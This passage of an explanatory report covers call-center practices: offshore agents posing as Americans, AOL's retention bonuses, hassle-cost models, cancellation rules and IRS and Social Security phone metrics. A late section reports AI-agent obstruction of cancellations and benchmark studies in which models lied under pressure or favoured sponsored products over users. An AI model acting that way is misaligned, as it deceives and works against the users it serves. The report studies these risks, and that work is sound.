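The best-supported explanation is that contractors' agents often lack the knowledge or authority to fix problems, and that language difficulties make some calls worse. A company could test this directly by letting a random group of its offshore agents approve refunds and replacement parts, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how many of their customers call again. *Exploring customer reactions to offshore call centers* recommends giving these agents more training and authority, but many companies instead tried to make them sound American.

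### Posing as Americans

Poster (2007), in *Who's On the Line?*, studied Indian call centers that served US firms and found managers asking employees to pose as Americans, which she calls "national identity management." *Identities on call* (2013) reports that agents in such centers took Western names, learned foreign accents, and used scripts suggesting that they were near the caller.

These practices differ in how much they deceive. An agent named Rajesh who introduces himself as Roger gives the caller a name that may be easier to catch over a bad line. If he slows down and softens some consonants, she may understand him better. If he then says he's in Ohio, that lie doesn't help her understand him, and it may change what she decides to tell him.

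The University of Kent's *Body is central to identity manipulation in call centre work* describes research at two outsourcing companies in India between 2010 and 2012. To prepare agents for the role, trainers worked on their voices, posture and dress, even though callers would never see them. Trainers also used images of Americans to help agents picture the customers they would serve.

Employers can defend some of this concealment. Many callers judge agents by where they work, and an alias or a trained accent gives agents a chance to solve the problem before prejudice interferes. An alias also protects an agent's privacy when a caller becomes abusive. Whitaker and colleagues cite one survey in which 81% of customers disapproved of offshore customer service but only 16% were boycotting a company over it. An employer might conclude that most customers will tolerate offshoring if nobody draws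 their attention to it.

That argument is a much weaker defense of lying about location, because the customers who disapprove most are the ones who most want to know. Some have practical reasons. In 2015, AT&T settled with the FCC after call-center staff in three foreign countries accessed customer information and sold it to people who wanted to unlock stolen phones. Staff at home can steal data too, but a caller who wrongly believes the agent is in Ohio can't consider the agent's real location when deciding whether to read out her card number. Customers who later mistook chatbots for people faced a similar problem.

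The deception was hard on agents too. They had to solve the caller's problem while keeping up an invented identity, and *Identities on call* found that cultural differences and the use of the telephone made this harder. Some kept their work identity strictly separate from the rest of their lives, while others used parts of it outside work and developed what the study calls hybrid identities. Many also worked through the night because their American customers were awake then.

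*Imperial Neutrality*, an essay whose author worked in an Indian call center, describes agents who felt infantilized and embarrassed as they learned to suppress their own ways of speaking. They studied a country they would never visit and gained skills that were useless in any other industry. Good English also carries status in India, so the job could be both prestigious and humiliating.

Concealment also makes the research on satisfaction harder to interpret. If some customers believed they were talking to someone in the United States, a survey would understate how much customers minded offshoring. A company therefore can't use the 1.25-point drop to predict what would happen if its agents announced their location at the start of every call.

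### Software that changes the accent

Software can now do part of what accent trainers did. Sanas, a California startup, sells a program that makes offshore agents sound more American to callers. eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?* quotes Sanas co-founder Sharath Narayana as saying the technology has "helped create thousands of new jobs in India." He says India lost its position as the largest call-center hub to the Philippines partly because of concerns about accents. His company profits from the claim about jobs, which would need independent evidence to support it.

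The software could spare agents some of the training and strain that the research in India describes. It could also help callers who are hard of hearing or have a bad connection. But it removes one of the few clues callers have to the agent's location, and it doesn't help when the script doesn't fit the problem or the agent can't approve a refund. A company could keep most of the benefit and avoid the deception by telling callers where the agent is and that software is altering the agent's voice.

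Tools that reduce language barriers may also move more work abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI might now have a similar effect on trade in labor.

### Proposals to make companies disclose location

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make customer service agents state their location at the start of a conversation. A customer who reached someone abroad could ask for an immediate transfer to an agent in the United States. *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), a summary from Gallego's office, lists exceptions for emergency services and for customers who could reasonably be expected to know that the agent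 is abroad. The bill would also require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to provide a human in the United States on request.

Other parts of the bill would penalize offshoring itself. According to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, employers that move a call center abroad, or contract out at least 30% of its call volume to other countries, would have to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice. They would then go on a public list and generally lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans.

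The FCC's proposal, adopted in March 2026 for public comment, covers phone, cable and satellite-TV companies, including the internet service they sell. Its main provisions would:

- require companies to tell customers at the start of a call that someone outside the United States is handling it, and to transfer the call to a US center on request;
- limit the share of calls that companies handle abroad, possibly to 30%;
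- require offshore staff to be proficient in "American Standard English";
- keep calls involving passwords, bank details and other sensitive information in the United States.

Disclosure at the start of the call lets the customer ask for a transfer before she has explained her problem, but how the transfer works matters just as much. The FCC proposes that transferred callers should wait no longer than those who go straight to a US center, and asks whether a transfer is complete when the phone rings or only when someone answers. If ringing is enough, a company can report every transfer as complete while customers are still waiting. If the US agent works for another contractor with the same script, the customer may gain little from the transfer.

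Larkin (2026) reports in *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules* that Nasscom argues the proposal unfairly targets all foreign call centers, uses vague wording and would raise costs for customers. Higher labor costs would give companies another reason to automate. The FCC could reduce that risk by setting standards for how quickly companies solve customers' problems, wherever the agent works.

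A separate FCC proposal from October 2025 would have phones display a mark on calls from abroad. Contact Center Pipeline warns that this could leave offshore centers with "near-zero answer rates" for calls about debts, sales and healthcare. If the magazine is right, part of the offshore business depends on people not knowing where a call comes from.

None of these disclosure rules was in force by November 2026. The Senate bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, and the FCC's plans were still proposals.

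### Call-center employment in 2026

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that global call-center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the past eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone can't show that chatbots caused it.

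In the Philippines, contact centers and related business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth doesn't necessarily contradict the global drop that Revelio Labs found. The Philippine total includes office work other than answering calls and stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest drop in its most recent quarter. Companies may also have cut staff in rich countries faster than in cheaper ones.

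J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, points out that a growing workforce can hide jobs lost to AI, because the industry might have hired more people without it. The industry's original target was 2.5 million workers by 2028, counting IT and other outsourced services, but its best case is now 2.14 million. He thinks the lower figure partly corrects an ambitious forecast, since the old target required growth of 9.6% a year.

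Workers who leave call centers seldom move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

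## AOL's cancellation line and the profit in unhelpful service

Offshored agents working from a script often can't give callers what they ask for. AOL's cancellation agents could close an account in minutes, but AOL paid them to keep accounts open.

America Online (AOL) sold dial-up internet access, usually through a free trial that became a monthly charge unless the customer canceled in time. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term "negative option" for arrangements like this, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to pay. In 2005 AOL had more than 21 million US subscribers. To cancel, customers had to phone, fax or write, and most phoned. Their calls went to agents AOL called "save employees" or "retention consultants."

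### Paying agents to keep customers

Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, investigated AOL after subscribers complained that it kept billing them after they had canceled. His findings are in an August 2005 settlement, which AOL later attached to its *Petition to Reopen Proceedings and Modify Order* (2009). To earn a bonus, an agent had to "save" a minimum share of the people who called to cancel, which AOL set at 48% in 2002 and raised to 49% in August 2004.

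An October 2003 AOL guide gave the example of "Johnny Saver," who earned a $3,115 bonus in one month. He had recorded 655 saved customers who did not cancel within 24 hours and 320 who did not cancel within 90 days. Agents who missed the minimum got no bonus, and AOL might send them for more training or rule them out for promotion.

A minimum like this makes the last few saves of the month worth far more than the others. An agent who takes 1,300 calls in a month needs 624 saves to reach 48%, and with 623 she loses the whole bonus. If she is one short on the last afternoon and the caller won't accept any offer, she can keep arguing until he gives in, or tell him she has canceled the account and leave it open. He probably won't find out until his next bill, so the lie counts as a 24-hour save. The 90-day measure is harder to cheat, because most people would notice the charge and call back by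 then.

The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, a 2006 settlement with AOL, lists customer complaints that agents had misled callers about how to cancel, promised cancellations they never carried out and transferred calls for no reason. AOL admitted no violation in Florida or New York, and Spitzer concluded only that its practices had probably led to the problems or created an atmosphere that encouraged them. AOL monitored random calls and retrained, warned or fired agents it caught ignoring cancellations, but its pay scheme still rewarded every agent it didn't catch.

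### The FTC and New York settlements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the first to act, alleging in its *Complaint* (2003) that AOL had failed to make sure cancellations went through, so many people who had asked to leave kept paying. Under the order that followed in January 2004, AOL had to get a customer's informed consent before recording them as staying. It also had to mail them a letter within five business days, with a form to return if they had wanted to cancel.

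The letters gave customers a remedy, but customers had to read them, fill in the form and mail or fax it back. When AOL asked the FTC in 2009 to let it stop sending the letters, its lawyers pointed out that customers could easily disregard them and had to pay the return postage. AOL kept paying the bonuses after the order took effect, and seven months later it raised the minimum save rate.

In the New York settlement, AOL agreed to drop the minimum within 60 days. An independent company would then check with each "saved" customer that they had agreed to stay, and AOL could pay bonuses only for confirmed saves. AOL also paid $1.25 million, about 66 cents for each of its New York subscribers, and offered refunds of up to four months' charges.

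Independent checks remove an agent's incentive to falsely record that a customer agreed to stay, because the customer will tell the checker that he wanted to leave. The checks do much less to stop an agent from arguing until the customer gives up, since that customer may confirm that he is staying just to end the call.

### "Cancel the account"

In June 2006, ten months after the New York settlement, a customer named Vincent Ferrari recorded his attempt to cancel his AOL account and posted it on his blog. The call, which Randall Stross described in a New York Times column, took 21 minutes, including the menu and the queue. Ferrari spent five of those minutes with an agent who called himself John. AOL's own spokesman said Ferrari used the word "cancel" 21 times. When Ferrari said he didn't need, want or use the account, John asked whether he used it for business or school. The blog crashed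 when about 300,000 people tried to visit it at around the same time.

AOL apologized and said that John had violated its guidelines, and *AOL sales tactics revealed* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the company fired him. A month later, the consumer blog Consumerist obtained AOL's 81-page training manual, described in *AOL Retention Manual Revealed* (2006). In it, AOL divided a cancellation call into six stages and told agents that "every Member that calls in to cancel their account is a hot lead." Consumerist concluded that John had got stuck in the second stage, "Discovery," in which agents asked questions to learn what might persuade the customer to stay. His questions followed his training, but AOL was partly right that he had violated its guidelines, since the manual also told agents never to get angry with or criticize a customer.

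AOL wouldn't comment on whether the manual was real. In Consumerist's *NYT Notes AOL Manual Upload, Questions Raised* (2006), former agents said it was real and that managers cared only about each agent's save rate. They said agents lied when ordinary sales tactics failed.

The call is weaker evidence against the minimum save rate than it first appears, because AOL was supposed to have dropped the minimum months earlier. According to Stross, however, agents' bonuses still depended on how many customers they persuaded to stay. Without the minimum, agents no longer risked suddenly losing a whole month's bonus, but they still had a reason to keep talking.

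AOL defended these calls as a way to tell customers about features they had missed or offer them a lower price. Some callers did benefit. One commenter on Consumerist's article claimed to have used AOL free for three years by calling to cancel whenever a free period was about to end. Half of all callers who wanted to cancel stayed, but that figure combines people who got a good deal with people who gave up. Containment rates similarly combine customers who got help with customers who gave up.

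Stross calculated that the three million members who left AOL in a year spent about 250 work-years on cancellation calls, assuming ten minutes each. He found that Netflix let customers cancel online in three clicks.

Ten days after Ferrari posted the recording, AOL told agents to make no more than two offers before canceling an account, according to Consumerist's *AOL Updates Retention “Offer Matrix”* (2006). In August it began letting members switch to free accounts. The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online* (2007) reports that a further settlement, with 48 states and the District of Columbia, also required AOL to offer online cancellation. It was the company's fifth agreement with regulators about cancellations since 1998. By then AOL was giving away much of what it had charged for, so it had less to lose when members canceled.

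### A model of profitable hassle

AOL paid its agents bonuses for obstructing customers. A company can get a similar result without bonuses by limiting what its first-level agents can do. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show when this is profitable.

In the model, some customers are dissatisfied and ask for compensation. They first speak to an agent who can pay only up to a limit. To get more, they must escalate to a manager. Escalating has a hassle cost, the time, effort and annoyance the customer must spend to obtain a remedy. The customer therefore escalates only if the extra money is worth more than the hassle. If her claim is worth v, the first agent offers a, and the hassle cost is h, she escalates when

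v − a > h.

This example reduces the model to this rule and uses invented numbers. Of 100 dissatisfied customers, 50 have lost $20, 30 have lost $50 and 20 have lost $100. For each customer, the hassle of escalating is equivalent to losing $35, and each escalated call takes $10 of a manager's time.

| First-level agents can pay | Paid on $20 claims | Paid on $50 claims | Paid on $100 claims | Managers' time | Total cost |
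|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Up to $20 | $1,000 | $600 | $2,000 | $200 | $3,800 |
| Nothing | $0 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $500 | $4,000 |

With a limit of $20, customers who lost $50 could gain another $30 by escalating, but that would take $35 worth of hassle, so they accept the $20 and give up. Those who lost $100 escalate and receive the full amount. The company saves $700, but customers lose $900 in compensation and another $700 in time and annoyance.

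A company saves less if it gives its first-level agents no authority. The customers who lost $50 then have enough to gain from escalating, so the company pays them in full and also pays for the managers' time. A small credit offered early can therefore be the cheapest way to stop a customer from asking for more.

The saving depends on how much of a hassle it is to escalate. If escalating cost only $25, the customers who lost $50 would escalate past the $20 limit, and the company would spend $5,000, more than if it had let every agent pay in full. It could raise the limit, but no customer in the example will give up more money than escalating would cost her. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), which presents an early version of the model, found that the two-level system is profitable only if hassle costs are high enough. It also found that companies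 give first-level agents more authority when the product is expensive, probably because customers with a lot at stake would escalate anyway.

Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a company can earn more with two levels of customer service than with one, because customers with smaller claims don't escalate and neither do some people with false claims. The second reason is a fair defense of some hassle. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about the research, gives the example of a customer who has to bring a laptop to a shop to prove it is broken. Someone lying about a fault can't pass that test. But forty minutes on hold burdens an honest customer as much as a dishonest one, so a company worried about fraud should ask for evidence and keep the wait short.

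The research also included interviews with call-center managers. One center in India, which handled calls for a seller of language-learning products, barred its first-level agents from giving refunds. The agents told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the US headquarters during business hours. This matches the model closely, but one center can't show how common the practice is. Zhu told the Star Tribune, for *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured customer service across industries. The model shows that hassle can be profitable. Showing how often companies profit from it would require data on claims, escalations and payouts.

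### When hassle stops paying

Customers who feel cheated may leave. In the example, the company saves $700 by underpaying 30 people. If three of them switch to a competitor and each would have brought in $300 of future profit, the company loses $900 and would have done better to pay everyone.

This is why the result is weaker in competitive markets and for companies that need customers to stay for years. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that such companies use fewer levels and offer more compensation, though they probably charge higher prices to pay for it. A customer who never complains might prefer a cheaper company with worse service. That choice is fair only if she knows about the service before she buys, and few companies tell customers in advance how hard it is to get a refund.

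A company's concern for its reputation protects customers less when they have nowhere else to go. Dukes and Zhu point to airlines and internet providers, which face little competition in many markets and attract many complaints. AOL fits this pattern less well because its customers were already leaving in large numbers, many of them for faster connections. It may have decided that one more month's fee was worth more than a good reputation with customers who would soon leave anyway.

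Hassle also burdens some people more than others. Dukes and Zhu cite research finding that older people have more trouble using online complaint systems and that Black and Latino customers are less likely to complain than college-educated white customers. A company could apply the same rules to every caller and still pay these groups less.

### Telling obstruction from neglect

A company can have long waits without wanting customers to give up. If it forecasts calls badly, it will have queues even if it would happily pay every claim. One way to tell neglect from obstruction is to ask whether the company would remove the obstacle if doing so cost nothing. An obstructive company would still refuse, because the obstacle saves it money.

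Pay rules and internal documents can help show whether unhelpful service is deliberate. In its 2003 complaint, the FTC treated AOL's failures as neglect, alleging that the company had not made sure agents processed cancellations. Spitzer's investigators looked at how AOL paid its agents and found that the pay gave them a reason not to process cancellations.

Internal documents also played a part in the FTC's case against Amazon over Prime. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled customers using "dark patterns," designs that push people into choices they didn't mean to make, and had deliberately made it complicated to cancel. According to TV Tech's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*, the documents included a comment that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and a description of unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer." These remarks suggest that some employees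 knew about unwanted enrollments, but they offer less evidence of why the cancellation process was complicated.

Amazon settled on September 25, 2025, the second day of the trial. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). In a statement quoted in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025), Amazon said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law." The case ended before a jury could decide whether Amazon had meant to trap people.

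### US cancellation rules in 2026

A regulator can avoid the question of intent by setting a standard for the process itself. In late 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC can still sue companies one at a time under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the 2010 law it used against Amazon.

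Cities and states have started to fill the gap, so for now, how easily Americans can cancel a subscription depends partly on where they live. New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*). *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) describes wide support for such laws.

*Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial apps, proposes a test that an auditor could apply without reading a company's email. The auditor counts the steps, inputs and prompts needed to join and to leave, and the company fails if leaving takes more. AOL would have failed, since customers could join on a screen but had to phone, fax or write to leave. The test works well for web pages, where steps are easy to define. In a chat, a request to cancel takes one step if the chatbot carries it out immediately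 and 21 if it keeps asking why, so an auditor would have to count messages as well.

### When an LLM does the obstructing

Dukes and Zhu wrote in The Conversation that companies were already using chatbots as first-level agents. They said some systems monitored the tone and pace of a caller's voice and transferred the call only if the caller sounded angry enough to leave the company. "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode," Zhu told the Star Tribune. In the model's terms, such a system estimates how likely each customer is to escalate or leave, and the company pays only those it expects to do so.

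An LLM agent would make obstruction cheaper. Postal auditors estimated that a human agent's time costs 79 cents a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute argument about canceling costs the company $7.90, which gives it some reason to let the customer go. The voice agents in the tests described earlier cost 19 to 63 cents for a whole call. An LLM agent also doesn't tire or get embarrassed, and it can tailor its arguments using everything the company knows about the customer.

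Other changes would help customers. An LLM agent earns no commission, so it has no financial reason to lie about a cancellation. If a company instructs it to obstruct customers, that instruction exists in writing, and a regulator can demand to see it. Customers may also use their own LLM agents to wait on hold and argue for them, which would make escalating less of a hassle and obstruction less profitable.

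The model's developer can also forbid it to follow some of the company's instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets a company restrict what Claude helps with but not turn Claude against the people using it. Whatever the company's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their interests, for instance by inventing a deadline. It should also refuse to help a company break consumer-protection law.

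OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks the deploying company's instructions above the user's. It also has a general rule against misleading users, whether through false statements or by leaving out facts that would change their understanding. The first version, published in May 2024, includes an example very similar to AOL's cancellation line. A company tells the model not to cancel subscriptions and to give customers reasons to stay. In the approved response, the model first asks why the customer wants to leave. When the customer insists, it says it can't cancel the account itself and explains where to get help.

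The two documents would rule out much of what AOL's customers complained about, including false claims that an account was closed. Anthropic's is more explicit about users' protections, while OpenAI's example shows more clearly how much persuasion a company may ask for. Neither requires the company to let the chatbot cancel anything. A company can still use the arrangement in Dukes and Zhu's model without lying to customers, by withholding that ability, having the chatbot admit that it can't help, and sending the customer to a phone line with a long queue.

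### Tests of whether models comply

Written rules protect customers only if models follow them under pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then gave them roles and instructions that created a reason to lie and checked whether their answers contradicted those beliefs. This separates lying from being wrong, which matters because chatbots also invent company policies without being told to. Many leading models of the time lied often when pressed, and larger models weren't more honest even though they had more factual knowledge.

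In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how models handle conflicts between a company's interests and a user's. Most of the models favored the company in many of these situations, and some recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as an equally good alternative. Recommending a sponsored product isn't always deceptive, since human salespeople do it every day, but a user who thinks the assistant is working for her would want to know about the sponsorship.

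These tests cover lying and biased recommendations. A test of obstruction would give a model instructions like AOL's and have simulated customers ask to cancel. Researchers could count how many times each customer had to ask before the model closed the account or explained how to close it, then check the account to see whether the model had told the truth. Running the test with and without a target for retaining customers would show whether the target changes the model's behavior, as it seems to have changed the behavior of AOL's agents.

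## How the IRS and Social Security count their callers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, and the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, have both published telephone figures that leave out many callers who got no help. Neither agency has subscriptions to protect, unlike AOL, which profited when callers gave up on canceling. Government auditors have examined how each agency calculates its figures, in more detail than companies usually reveal about their own.

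### The Level of Service formula

For more than two decades the IRS's best-known measure of its phone service was the "Level of Service," which commissioners often cited in testimony, as Johnson and Holtzblatt write in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* The IRS describes it as a measure of whether callers who ask for a person can reach one. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who reports independently to Congress, gives the formula in her 2025 annual report:

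Level of Service = (A + M) / (A + M + E + Q + B + D)

Here A is the number of calls that staff answer and M is the number of information messages. The other letters stand for the number of failed calls: E during emergency closures, Q because the caller hung up in the queue, B because of busy signals or network faults, and D because of disconnections.

Suppose 200 people call. During the menu, 100 hang up, another 27 hang up in the queue, and staff answer the other 73. The Level of Service formula leaves out people who hang up before joining a queue, so it gives 73%, although staff answered only 37% of all the calls.

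The IRS also leaves out calls that it sends to automated responses, and it calculates its headline figure, the Level of Service, only for its Accounts Management lines, which take general questions about refunds, notices and accounts. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, counted 33 of these lines in fiscal year 2024. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025) reports that another 27 staffed lines handled about a third of the calls that staff answered. For the 2024 filing season, from January to mid-April, the IRS announced a Level of Service of 88%, but the figure across all 60 staffed lines was 63%.

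### From 73% to 21%

In the 2026 filing season, the IRS's Level of Service was 73%, while its staff answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, or 21%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). A year earlier, they had answered 12.4 million of 50.2 million, or 25%. The average hold rose from 8 minutes to 14. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reports that the IRS cut its customer service representatives by 22% between the two seasons, and that the people it hired late in 2025 had less experience than those who left.

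The Associated Press story *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) gives two figures that fall between the extremes.

| Calls counted, 2026 filing season | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Main lines, by the Level of Service formula | 73% |
| Calls to the major main lines | 59% |
| Calls to compliance lines, which handle debts and audits | 34% |
| All calls to the IRS | 21% |

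The 21% figure is too low because it counts callers who only wanted a recorded message as failures. The ten busiest staffed lines received about 16.7 million calls, and staff answered about 8 million of them. For a caller who needed a person, the chance of reaching one was probably closer to one in two than to either figure in the debate.

A caller's chance of reaching IRS staff depended heavily on the reason for calling. Staff answered 78% of calls to the tax law line, after an average hold of 4 minutes. On the line for people who can't pay their tax bill in full, they answered 31%, after 45 minutes. The Taxpayer Protection Program line was the worst of the ten, with 19% of calls answered. The IRS freezes some refunds because it suspects identity theft, and the taxpayers affected call this line to prove who they are. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a caller would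 need about five attempts on average, and more than a third of callers would still not have reached anyone after five. These callers can't just give up and try a website later, because the IRS holds their money until they verify their identity.

The Level of Service also varied with the season. On the main lines it was 92% in January 2024 and 48% in June, after the IRS had moved staff back to other work. For the whole fiscal year it was 65%, well below the 88% the commissioner reported to Congress.

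### Transfers and failed calls

The IRS's average wait has similar gaps. For the 2024 filing season, it reported an average of 3 minutes, again only for the main lines. Callers to compliance lines waited an average of 19 minutes. The IRS also counts each transfer as a new call. If a caller waits 8 minutes, explains her problem, and then waits 8 more for another department, the IRS records two 8-minute waits instead of a total of 16 minutes. TIGTA found that in fiscal year 2024, staff transferred about 33% of calls, still unresolved, to at least one other person. Some of those transfers were necessary, for instance to reach an interpreter.

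Reaching a person raises the IRS's Level of Service, but callers who reach one don't always get help. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings from February to May 2025, all of callers who had reached a person, and judged that 52 calls fell short of acceptable service. In 13 calls, the line dropped or the representative disconnected before solving the problem. In nine more, the representative promised a transfer but the call ended instead. Fourteen callers got inaccurate information, and 20 spent too long on hold after someone had answered. Staff were courteous in more than 96% of the calls.

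In 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS widely publish its figures for all staffed lines throughout the year, but the IRS declined. It argued that the Level of Service doesn't show what callers experience, a point the auditors had also made, and that wait times for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public. Its better argument was that the Treasury and the White House budget office choose its official performance measures. But the IRS could still publish other measures alongside them, and the auditors pointed out that managers already monitored the figures for all staffed lines.

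### Idle phones and unopened mail

The Level of Service target also caused trouble inside the IRS. In the 2022 filing season, the Level of Service was around 15%. The Treasury Secretary set a goal of 85% for 2023, and the IRS met it by hiring about 5,000 more phone staff and reassigning others to the phones. Many of those who answer the main lines also process letters and amended tax returns, but IRS systems don't let them do this while they wait for a call.

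IRS main-line staff spent about 1.3 million hours of fiscal year 2025 waiting for calls, or about four minutes for every call they answered, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate. Some idle time is unavoidable, and even the 14 agents in the staffing example near the start are idle 29% of the time. The IRS wasted this time because staff couldn't work on letters between calls, and a higher phone target meant more staff waiting this way.

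The IRS had about 2.6 million amended returns and nearly 750,000 letters waiting during the 2025 filing season. People who hear nothing about a letter tend to phone. If someone calls in March about a letter she sent in November, and an agent tells her that nobody has read it yet, the call raises the Level of Service. By taking staff away from the mail, the IRS was creating some of the calls it then got credit for answering. This goes beyond the usual form of Goodhart's law, because pursuing the target also increased demand.

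For 2026 the IRS cut the target to 70%. Johnson and Holtzblatt attribute the cut to a hiring shortfall, because the IRS had wanted 3,500 new phone staff and found about two-thirds of them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service presents it as a choice to move staff to paperwork, and says many taxpayers with letters and account problems benefited. Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, had recommended that move. Both explanations can be true. The drop from 87% to 73% is therefore weak evidence that the IRS served people worse in 2026. The long waits on the debt and identity lines are stronger evidence, because the target didn't cover those lines in either year.

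### The measures that replaced it

On January 26, 2026, the IRS replaced the Level of Service with the Assistor Service Rate. The IRS describes the new measure as the old one plus live chats, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. Adding chats makes sense now that staff answer them, but the new rate still omits the callers whom the old formula left out. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, also promised figures for average speed of answer, abandonment and time on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt ask how these figures will count someone who hears an automated reply and then tries to reach a person. The announcement didn't explain this.

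The IRS also planned to launch a more ambitious measure, the Customer Response Rate, on October 1, 2026. It would divide the number of calls and chats that staff answer and paper cases they close by the total number of calls, chats and paper cases the IRS receives. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Automation and Metrics to Enhance the Taxpayer Experience*, in an update of August 4, 2026, described the measure as still in development. According to the update, the IRS "may begin establishing a baseline" in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, if its leaders approve. The IRS does not appear to have announced a launch since.

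Combining mail and phones in one figure would remove the reward for neglecting the mail entirely, but it could still favor the phones. An identity theft case that has lasted 20 months would count the same as a two-minute call about a form. Suppose the IRS answers 20 million of 30 million calls and chats and closes 3 million of 5 million paper cases. The combined rate is 23 million out of 35 million, or 66%. If a paper case takes as long as three or four calls, managers could close 300,000 more cases by answering a million fewer calls, but the combined rate would fall to 64%.

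The IRS describes the result as the share of inquiries "resolved," but answering a call doesn't necessarily resolve the caller's problem. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked the IRS to also check whether the problem was resolved.

### The dispute over voicebots

The IRS and the Taxpayer Advocate have also argued about the agency's voicebots, which answer spoken questions by phone. In fiscal year 2025, about 69.7 million callers on the main and compliance lines used a voicebot, and 34.3 million of them then transferred to a person. These were cold transfers, because the IRS's systems couldn't pass on what the caller had told the voicebot.

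The published measures give very different impressions of how well the voicebots work. One IRS division uses a containment rate for the voicebots it manages, which was 2.98% in fiscal year 2025. On the main line for individual taxpayers, 14.5 million of 23.4 million callers transferred to a person, and 38% did not. Another measure, Level of Service (Automation), was 70.5%, but it combines calls that staff answer with calls that automation completes, so it doesn't show how well the voicebots did.

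It also leaves out callers who hang up before they reach a queue, so a voicebot that drives many callers away can still raise the score. If staff answer 60 calls and 40 callers hang up in the queue, the score is 60%. If the agency then adds a voicebot that completes 50 calls, and another 50 callers get annoyed with it and hang up before they reach a queue, the score rises to 110 out of 150, or 73%. The completed calls are added to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the hang-ups to neither. With the 50 hang-ups included, the score would be 55%.

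The Taxpayer Advocate asked the IRS to measure whether its bots give accurate answers and resolve people's problems. The IRS replied that it already surveys users about their satisfaction, how easy the bot was to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected that a satisfaction survey can't show why an interaction failed.

The IRS has a point, because asking whether a bot helped is close to asking whether it solved the problem, and even the agency's cruder yes-or-no surveys produced useful results. From January to August 2025, the share of respondents who said the bot hadn't helped was 49% for the refund-status voicebot, 60% for the amended-return voicebot and 80% for the website chatbot. But these surveys, like the Postal Service's, miss people who hang up in frustration, and respondents may not know that an answer was wrong. The IRS could test for wrong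 answers by having specialists read a sample of conversations, as T-Tech did with its LLM agent.

### How Social Security counts callbacks

In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Social Security's inspector general to check the agency's figures for phone wait times. The resulting audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), covers calls to the national 800 number from October 2024 through September 2025.

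A caller who wants to speak to an employee and faces an estimated wait of more than five minutes can hang up, keep her place in line and get a callback. If she accepts the first offer of a callback, the agency counts her wait as zero, however long the callback takes. It includes that zero in its average speed of answer, the figure it promoted most consistently. The published average for September 2025 was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited an average of 19 minutes, and those who took a callback waited an average of 62.

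The share of callers counted as zero can be inferred from these figures. If p is that share, then

(1 − p) × 19 = 7,

which gives p = 63%. Replacing their zeros with the 62 minutes they actually waited gives

0.63 × 62 + 0.37 × 19 = 46 minutes.

The same calculation works for other months.

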